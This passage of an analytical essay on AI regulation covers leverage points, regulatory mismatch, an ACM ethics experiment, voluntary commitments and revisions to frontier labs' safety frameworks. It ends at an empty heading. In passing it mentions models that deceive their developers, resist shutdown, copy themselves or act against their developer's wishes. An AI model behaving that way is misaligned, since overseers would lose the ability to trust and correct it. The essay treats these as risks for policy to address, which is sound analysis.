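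The comparison makes Paz's argument about AI plausible, but does not measure anything about AI. He acknowledges that AI rules are too new, and the data too fragmented, for a comparable analysis. Universities can follow thousands of students through the same curriculum, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The dropout research does not show how much harm an AI law would displace, or whether that would outweigh the harm the law prevented.

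### How well the ranking holds up

Meadows first wrote her list on a flip chart, out of frustration, during a meeting about world trade. She drew on decades of systems analysis but did not measure the effect of each type of change. In *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, Murphy (2022) points out that she relied on argument, experience and feedback from colleagues, and that nobody had formally validated the ranking in the 25 years since. Meadows herself called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and wrote that every item had exceptions.

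Later research has used the ranking more than it has tested it. In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, a review with the same main title as the 2017 paper, Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020) classified the interventions in 301 studies of food and energy systems. Of these interventions, 41 percent concerned parameters, 17 percent feedbacks, 37 percent design and 5 percent intent. This supports the complaint that researchers rarely study goals, but not the broader claim that they neglect deep changes, since design was almost as common as parameters. The review did not compare how well the four types worked.

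Whether a rule has any effect can depend on a number. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding random noise. Its users choose two numbers that determine how strong the protection is, and large enough values leave the data almost unprotected. A law that required differential privacy without limiting those numbers could therefore achieve nothing, even though it would change the rules, which Meadows ranked high.

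A defender of Meadows can reply that this is one of the critical numbers she allowed for, and can say the same of the fines in the earlier deterrence example, where a larger penalty made delay cheaper than an early release. But if every number that works is treated as an exception, and every goal that fails is said not to have been the real goal, no evidence could count against the ranking. To test it fairly, researchers have to classify each rule before they know its results.

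Writing a goal into law also does not make companies pursue it. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* (Allen and Malekpour, 2023) describes countries that passed carbon prices or mandatory targets for cutting emissions, then repealed them after powerful interests lobbied against them. The energy industry had not adopted the targets as its own, even though they were law. An AI law whose stated purpose is safety could also be repealed, or it could remain in force while companies continue to compete on speed.

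Meadows expected this resistance, and wrote that a system resists change more strongly at higher leverage points. Her ranking therefore describes how much a change would do if it happened, but a government deciding where to spend its effort also has to consider how likely the change is. Suppose a campaign to change the AI industry's goals would halve the harm from AI but has a 2 percent chance of success. A campaign for larger fines would cut harm by 5 percent and has a 60 percent chance. The expected reductions are 1 percent and 3 percent, so the campaign for fines is the better choice even though its effect would be a tenth as large.

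Murphy also points out that a policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the best place for each to intervene may differ. Fischer and Riechers (2019) note in *A leverage points perspective on sustainability* that shallow changes can also make deeper ones possible. For instance, a fine large enough to make a company test properly might give its engineers the experience and authority to insist on testing later.

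Some findings would count clearly against the systems view. One would be that changing only a fine or threshold in a law made developers test more thoroughly for years, without moving the risk elsewhere. Another would be that a lasting change in what companies valued did not change their testing or release decisions.

### Rules that miss their target

Sceptics of regulation agree that companies adapt, but they put more of the blame on the people writing the rules. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns against what a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking. Officials who work this way adopt a solution before they understand the problem or have established that there is one.

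Guha and colleagues are more sympathetic to regulation but share part of this worry. They compare the alarm about AI with the alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, when a company announced that it had made a life form with a computer. Commentators feared that amateurs would soon make bioweapons at home, and some called for urgent regulation. The amateurs were mostly beginners, and their movement proved fairly harmless, at least for the time being.

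The authors use the term regulatory mismatch for a rule that does not address the harm behind it. One of their examples is a proposal to restrict large language models to prevent bioweapons. They found pointers on Wikipedia similar to those chatbots had given students in an exercise at MIT, and suggested that inspecting laboratories that might make dangerous DNA to order could do more good. The exercise used chatbots from 2023, so the comparison cannot show how much a current model would help. The case for inspecting laboratories depends less on how capable models are, because an attacker with good instructions would still need somewhere to make the pathogen.

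Even a rule that addresses the right harm may become outdated as the technology changes. Developers update their models constantly, and Guha and colleagues note that a regulator must decide which updates require a new registration or audit. If every update does, the paperwork delays security fixes, but if few do, the model in use may differ greatly from the one that was audited. A forum post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, illustrates another problem with a fictional story in which a safety researcher wants to keep investigating a possible danger, but her manager tells her to check the model against standards that Congress passed before a key technique existed.

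Meadows made a similar observation about fishing. Traditional controls were enough until radar and drift nets let a few operators wipe out the fish. She proposed strengthening controls as whatever they control grows stronger or, better still, slowing that growth, as a driver slows a car instead of asking for better brakes. Most sceptics of AI regulation describe the problem in much the same way but would reject her remedy.

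Supporters of regulation reply that a law can leave the details to documents that are easier to update, as management-based regulation does. Guha and colleagues see a problem with this too. If Congress passes only general principles, companies and government agencies will have to decide what the principles mean, and companies have an interest in choosing interpretations that are easy to comply with. Guha and colleagues prefer a duty to report incidents, like those in aviation and medicine, because regulators would learn about new dangers as they appear and running the system would take little technical expertise.

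### What regulators can measure

A regulator that wants to enforce a principle such as fairness needs a way to measure it, and any single measure can mislead. Guha and colleagues discuss a guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The guideline treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects a protected group at less than 80 percent of the majority's rate. If software selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, and the software fails. To pass, companies commonly remove data closely correlated with sex or race. If that data was also the best predictor of job performance, the software passes but judges everyone less accurately.

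Two legitimate aims can also conflict. To measure racial bias, an agency needs data on people's race, but privacy law requires US federal agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. When an executive order told agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equally, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work. If a law requires both privacy and fairness but doesn't rank them, whoever applies it has to choose between them.

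Governments also have few people who could do the measuring. A US Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI had asked for 24 full-time staff, but a 2023 report that Guha and colleagues cite found one attorney listed under it. They propose that independent auditors do much of the checking. Companies could pay for audits through a common pool, and auditors could face limits on selling them other services, so that auditors have less reason to please the companies they check. Auditors also need agreed standards, which can take a long time to develop. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American accounting became standardised only after the stock market crash of 1929.

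AI rules may still have some effect despite this objection. Regulators can catch the worst cases with a crude measure, and they can sometimes judge a company's conduct without measuring the result. For example, an inspector does not need a theory of fairness to find that a company never ran the test it reported. The objection is strongest against laws that require a result nobody can yet measure, and weaker against laws that require a specific act.

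### Who pays, who writes the rules and who trusts them

Some compliance costs are the same for companies of every size. If a licence requires $2 million a year in legal work and documentation, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $10 million. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the research by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few wealthy companies and impede safety research. Outsiders find many faults in software they can examine freely. OSS-Fuzz, a project that scans open-source programs for security flaws, has found more than 30,000 issues.

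A legislature can exempt small companies, as California did from the strictest duties in SB 53, so this objection applies only to some laws. Economists have also measured what Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, cost companies, and those measurements are better evidence than a hypothetical licence.

Large companies may welcome a rule that hurts smaller rivals more than it hurts them, and may help to write it. Economists call this capture. In 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that host them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged Congress to regulate AI. Guha and colleagues warn that AI companies may support some rules because they want to consolidate power. But industry support alone is weak evidence of capture. As the two-firm example showed, a company can want its rivals bound by a rule because it would otherwise have to cut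 its own precautions.

A rule that serves established firms can still protect the public. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licences in health care. They also cite studies in which the quality of service improved after previously unregulated health professions were licensed. Companies would still have influence without the law, because they write most voluntary commitments themselves.

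The US administration has become the most powerful opponent of state AI laws. It has tried to override them, and its March 2026 framework urged Congress to set a single national standard, according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary scheme for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

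This opposition is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules achieve little, because a law that slows American developers must be changing something they do. A sceptic can hold both positions only by arguing that the law adds cost and delay without making the models safer. The demand for a single national standard is a separate argument, since a strict federal law would also spare companies from following different rules in each state.

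Finally, a rule can do harm if people trust it too much. Paz warns that audits and certificates can create a "false sense of control". Suppose a hospital tests every AI tool it buys and catches 60 of every 100 faulty ones, so 40 get through. The government then introduces a certificate that catches 40 of every 100. If the hospital relies on the certificate and stops its own tests, 60 faulty tools get through instead of 40. If it keeps testing, and the two checks catch faults independently of each other, 24 get through. Whether a weak certificate helps or harms therefore depends on how buyers respond to it, which researchers can observe.

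The sceptics' claims about safety and cost need separate tests. The safety claim would be weaker if developers covered by a law began to find and fix more faults than similar developers outside it, and continued to do so as their models changed. The cost claim would be weaker if small companies kept their market share after the law took effect. If paperwork grew while testing stayed the same, and smaller developers left the market, both claims would be right.

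## Do ethics guidelines change what developers decide?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in a randomised trial, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered 11 scenarios, each time choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure.

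One scenario drew on a lawsuit between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, which began after an engineer took Waymo's code home. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who had not, or 84 percent of each group. Most people chose the safer option without seeing the code of ethics, so it had little room to improve their answers.

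The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Two small groups often differ by chance, so a small study can reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose half of the professionals would choose a given action without the code. With 49 people in one group and 56 in the other, the standard error of the difference (how much it typically varies by chance) is √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or about 9.8 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, an effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, so the code would have had to move about 27 in every 100 professionals from one action to the other.

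Testing 11 scenarios makes an effect even harder to detect. Even if the code had no effect, 11 independent tests would have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one statistically significant result, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. The last column of the table shows the smallest detectable effect if the code influenced only one scenario.

| Participants | With the code | Without it | Detectable effect, one test | Detectable effect, 11 tests |
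|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 34 | 35 points | 47 points |
| Professionals | 49 | 56 | 27 points | 36 points |

A code that changed one decision in ten would be worth having, since it costs almost nothing to distribute. But the experiment had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect that size among professionals in any one scenario, even before the correction. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose the first action, compared with 50 percent of those without it. The study was too small to tell whether that gap was a real effect or chance.

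McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might give significant results. Others have described the finding more strongly. NC State, their university, announced it under the headline *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

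The control group had read that their company valued ethical standards, so the experiment also compared the code with a general reminder about ethics. If that reminder made both groups more careful, the experiment measured only the additional effect of the code.

Another scenario came from the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Afterwards, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the scandal. None of them had agreed to write test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The code of ethics made no such difference. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 with the code agreed to write the software, as did 21 of the 56 without it. McNamara and colleagues suggested that well-known cases might influence developers more than principles do. But students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who followed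 the story may already have cared more about ethics.

Finally, participants saw the code once, their answers had no consequences, and the experiment recorded only what they said they would do. Developers might respond differently if they had studied a code at university and heard colleagues cite it for ten years, or if they could lose their jobs for breaking it.

### What practitioners report

Most of the other evidence comes from asking people who build AI about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on matters such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.

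The review found that in many studies from 2019 to 2022, developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, but in more recent studies they usually did. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Companies have created specialist posts, and for some employees good documentation now counts towards performance targets. Guidance has also sometimes helped directly. Practitioners said a Google guidebook for product teams helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked.

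Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies give responsible-AI work less priority than other development, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract to apply. A principle such as fairness does not specify which of several conflicting measures an engineer should use. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because other details, such as job history, can reveal it.

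These counts show how often researchers encountered a complaint, not what share of companies it applies to. Of the studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review cannot separate the effect of guidelines from that of new laws, public scandals or the arrival of ChatGPT. Most of the studies also looked at older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

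The growth in specialist roles may not mean more people working on ethics. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked the "Responsible Tech workforce". Ethics-focused posts, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 percent of its jobs in 2021 to 8 percent in 2025, while technical jobs focused on compliance came to dominate. Unless the whole workforce grew more than sevenfold, the number of ethics-focused posts also fell.

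Surveys give a more flattering picture than interviews. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom were classed as having AI development experience. Of those 307, 24 percent said they always considered ethics principles in their work, 45 percent said they often did, and 12 percent said they rarely or never did. People tend to overstate their good behaviour in surveys, and the researchers did not check the answers against the respondents' work. A developer can also consider a principle and still decide against it.

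More usefully, the survey found that people who knew more about AI laws and government frameworks said they considered ethics more often. A person who scored one point higher on familiarity with them, on a five-point scale, scored about a quarter of a point higher on how often they considered ethics. This held after the researchers allowed for years of experience and familiarity with the principles themselves. However, people who already care about ethics may be more likely to read about AI law. The direction of influence is also unclear in the researchers' other analyses, in which a favourable view of regulation predicted more frequent attention to ethics and vice versa.

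Evidence from Europe is mixed as well. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness in studies of European practitioners, who often mentioned EU law. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, experienced Europeans were on average the least familiar with every principle except privacy, on which they matched North Americans. The regional difference in overall familiarity was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. European practitioners in the reviewed studies often said they knew about privacy because of the GDPR, so the privacy result is at least consistent with the idea that binding law makes people learn a principle.

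### How regulation helps employees argue for resources

Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies said that they used regulation to win support inside their companies. For example, an employee who wants two weeks to test a recruitment tool for bias can argue that testing is the right thing to do, or that the company may be unable to sell the tool in Europe without it. The second argument gives a manager who cares only about sales a reason to agree. Deng and colleagues report that the legal argument works particularly well in companies with established legal departments, where legal risk already gets attention and money.

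A law can have this effect before anyone enforces it. The review describes companies that wrote internal policies, hired staff and set aside resources because they expected regulation. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), argues that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect employees who raise ethical concerns.

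If practitioners are right, a guideline can help an employee decide what to ask for, and a law can help persuade the manager to agree. An experiment that gives people a guideline with no law behind it, as the ACM study did, would not measure this combined effect.

Law does not guarantee that the work gets done, though. A few of the reviewed studies looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. The evidence that regulation helps teams get resources comes mostly from practitioners' accounts of what persuaded their managers, which is weaker evidence than budgets and staffing records would be.

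### Why workshops and workplaces differ

Some developers do act on ethics when they face few obstacles. Cociancig, Heuer and Breiter held workshops in which AI developers in Germany designed prototypes for hypothetical uses. They found "a strong influence of ethics on design decisions", according to *AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025), a summary from the German research institute CAIS. The developers added technical safeguards for people who would use their systems or be affected by them.

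This finding is compatible with the ACM experiment, because the two studies asked different questions. The workshop researchers looked for the influence of ethics in general and used published guidelines to help classify what they saw. A developer who protected users' privacy out of personal conviction would be evidence that ethics influences decisions, but not that guidelines do. Cociancig's (2025) dissertation, *AI ethics unwrapped*, includes this research and concludes that developers' engagement with ethical values depended on the context, their individual motivations and users' interests.

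Adding a safeguard to a workshop prototype takes only a few minutes. At work, the same safeguard might delay a launch and need approval from a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. An engineer who adds the safeguard in the workshop could therefore leave it out at work without any change in beliefs.

Interviews support this explanation. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a study of engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to add but could not. They blamed deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed.

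The practitioners in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described similar obstacles. Their companies measured success with numbers that did not capture ethics, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. They also felt that raising concerns put them at personal risk, and several hesitated to let the researchers record or quote them. Interviewees have some reason to blame their employers instead of themselves, but their account fits the Volkswagen case, where engineers objected to the cheating software and told management but did not go to the authorities.

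Colleagues could in principle give engineers the support that their employers do not, and supporters of soft law expect much of it to come from professional norms. *Excuses, Excuses*, an analysis of AI developers' professional identity, finds that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong community to scrutinize the ethics of their choices. Without such a community, a guideline is less likely to become a norm, because an engineer who ignores it may never have to explain why.

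These accounts also fit Meadows's view that people work around rules that conflict with an organisation's goals. The engineers received new principles, but their companies still rewarded them for releasing products quickly. The interviews cannot show how much would change if the companies changed these rewards.

### What studies of business codes found

Companies in other industries have used codes of conduct for much longer. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether such codes work. About 35 percent found that codes were effective, 16 percent found a weak positive relationship, 33 percent found no significant relationship and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

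Counting studies in this way can make codes look either worse or better than they are. If every code had the same modest effect and every study had an even chance of detecting it, half of the studies would find nothing. But 61 percent of the studies relied on people's perceptions, and employees may describe a company as more ethical because they know it has a code. Well-run companies may also be more likely to adopt one. The studies used different measures of success, from less fraud and child labour to a better corporate reputation, and Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement to differences in definitions and methods. Kaptein had a professional interest in the subject, having helped more than 40 companies develop codes as a director at KPMG Integrity.

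Only five of the studies used laboratory experiments. In one, 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Some received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour, and they behaved more ethically than students whose letter did not mention ethics. The ACM experiment gave both of its groups some encouragement of this kind, which may be one reason the president's letter appeared to work and the ACM code did not.

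Later research also suggests that management matters. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that the existence of a code explained very little of the variation in unethical behaviour that people observed at work. The model explained 32 percent of that variation once it included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. This does not mean that a well-supported code cuts misconduct by 32 percent, and part of the association may exist because managers who promote a code well also prevent misconduct in other ways.

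Ethics codes can help people who mean well but have not noticed a problem, as with the product teams who used Google's guidebook. They can also help employees who know that an instruction is wrong and want something official to cite when they refuse it, though these employees need a manager who will accept the refusal. Critics who argue against all such codes overlook both groups. Ladd, for example, wrote in 1985 that the people who most need a code will ignore it and that good people already know what to do, as Kaptein and Schwartz recount.

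### An experiment that would settle the question

Deng and colleagues want researchers to test interventions in real companies instead of adding to the list of known problems. A good test would separate the effect of a guideline from the effect of having the time and authority to follow it. Researchers could assign product teams at random to four groups:

| | No new guideline | New guideline |
|---|---|---|
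| **Usual deadlines and approvals** | Comparison group | Guideline alone |
| **Reserved testing time and power to delay a release** | Authority alone | Guideline and authority |

All members of a team would have to be in the same group, because colleagues share documents and advice. With the company's agreement, researchers could plant faults in the teams' projects, such as making a medical model work much worse for older patients. They would record whether each team found and fixed the fault before the planned release, and remove any that remained. Assessors would not know which group a team belonged to. The trial should last at least a year, to measure more than the effect of first reading the guideline.

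If teams normally fix 30 percent of such faults, the researchers would need to observe about 350 faults with the guideline and 350 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent. Faults handled by the same team are not fully independent, so the trial would need more than that. If each team handled ten faults and its results were moderately similar (a correlation of 0.1), the trial would need about 135 teams in total. Testing whether the guideline worked better when teams also had authority would take about four times as many teams, if that extra benefit were also ten percentage points.

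If teams given only the guideline fixed more faults, companies would have good reason to distribute guidelines even if they changed nothing else. If the guideline helped only the teams that could delay a release, it would be useful mainly as a supplement to that authority. If teams with that authority did equally well with or without the guideline, companies could spend the money on testing time instead of guidelines. A large software company has enough product teams to run at least the smaller version of this trial, but a frontier developer that releases a few major models a year probably does not.

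## Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments?

A voluntary commitment is easier to check than an ethics guideline because it specifies what a particular company will do. The most detailed check so far covers eight promises that AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), protect the models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what the models can and cannot do.

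*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, to 83 percent for OpenAI.

### How the study scored a promise

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator covers the White House text's commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company earned this point if its published documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Both had made the team's assessments part of preparing for a launch and let the team use a full range of tools to block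 malicious users. OpenAI missed this point but earned 25 of the 30, so it scored 83 percent.

Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. They disagreed largely because the promises were vague. For example, nobody had defined what a company must do to "advance privacy", so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

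Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with an average score of 17 percent. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, though some of those 11 mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but these scores were inflated because half of the 16 signatories did not make models that produce images or audio and so had nothing to label.

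### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. They used only documents the companies had published, and just one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. But for every security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

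A point also does not mean that the promise changed what a company did. The researchers looked for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could get credit for something it was already doing. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

The study did not score the companies before they signed, so it cannot estimate the effect of the promises, but the scores suggest that earlier differences between the companies affected the results. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged under 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the promises better. They recommend that companies report, six months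 after signing, what they have changed.

In 2024, a year after companies first signed the commitments, the publication Transformer reported that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding outsiders who report faults excluded faults in its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, partly because the wording was so loose that even a scheme with large gaps arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments also mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

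### The Seoul commitments and late safety reports

Companies made more specific commitments in Seoul in May 2024 than they had to the White House. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level.

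The three best-known frontier developers had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish required nothing new from them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit, according to its list of versions. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are better evidence that the promise had an effect, because they published their first frameworks in February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit. But that effect was on whether companies published frameworks, and the Paris summit did little to test what was in them. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes how companies had to present their frameworks in hotels around the city because the organisers had pushed discussion of risk off the main programme.

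The signatories had also promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, but some safety reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a document describing the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own view of which releases count, so a company in a hurry can technically keep its promise by deciding that a release falls outside it.

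Companies can also rush their tests. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

### What changed in the safety frameworks

Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. The table lists the main revisions the three developers made through July 2026, with the reason each company gave. The Anthropic entries come mostly from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

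| Date | Company | Main changes | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added measures against models that deceive their developers; said its adoption of the framework might depend on rivals | Some measures protect society only if all developers take them |
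| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | The dropped promise added needless complexity |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Added categories for risks that need more research; dropped persuasion; allowed changes to safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model | Focus on the risks of severe harm |
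| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at its third safety level | The threats at that level did not warrant it |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation; sharpened its definitions of critical capabilities | Keep the strictest measures for the gravest threats |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its promise to pause whatever rivals did; added regular risk reports and some outside review | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe |
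| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added earlier warning levels; raised its security standard for misuse risks | Act before a risk becomes critical |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Required full risk reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; required public notice of redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Google DeepMind's later changes mostly made its framework stricter, so the table does not show a steady retreat. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. In 2026 the company raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

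Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, and it later extended the interval to six months. It disclosed the delay along with other lapses, such as tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk and the extra days had produced better tests. A critic could object that the company loosened a limit after missing it. But without the commitment there would have been no deadline, and outsiders would probably never have heard about the weak tests.

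The insider-theft change is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it was about to matter, in May 2025, the same month it first applied its third safety level to a model. The company said the weapons risk at that level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by an employee. That may be right, but a company that found the requirement too expensive could have given the same explanation.

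### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework allowed the release of "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Part of the change was in labels, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

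The clause about rivals changed more. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, checks that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

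A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, keeping a second model off the market prevents few attacks. But the clause also gives one careless company more influence over other companies' safeguards. Suppose five developers promise strict safeguards and four of them have a clause like OpenAI's. If the fifth releases a dangerous model, the other four may loosen their safeguards, and each can truthfully cite that release as the reason. Whether they do depends on how strictly they apply their own conditions, and no outsider has to approve the decision.

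Critics had mixed views of the rest of the 2025 revision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, particularly on models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company, but so vague about safeguards that it was not much of a commitment. OpenAI argued that the risk from persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and moved the subject to its terms of service. Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed out that the old top threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

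### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Many people had understood this as a firm commitment to stop, whatever rivals did. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

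Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, governments had done less than the company hoped. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had found that no company could yet protect its model weights against the most capable states, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

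The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. If a competitor without such an argument is level or ahead, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause, which would lose it more customers than in the other two cases.

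Anthropic also acknowledged that this case had not yet arisen. This means it withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep or break it, which is more honest than breaking it but leaves outsiders with less to rely on. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that withdrawing a promise makes people trust a company's next promise less, even when the company has a strong reason.

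### OpenAI's pause in 2026

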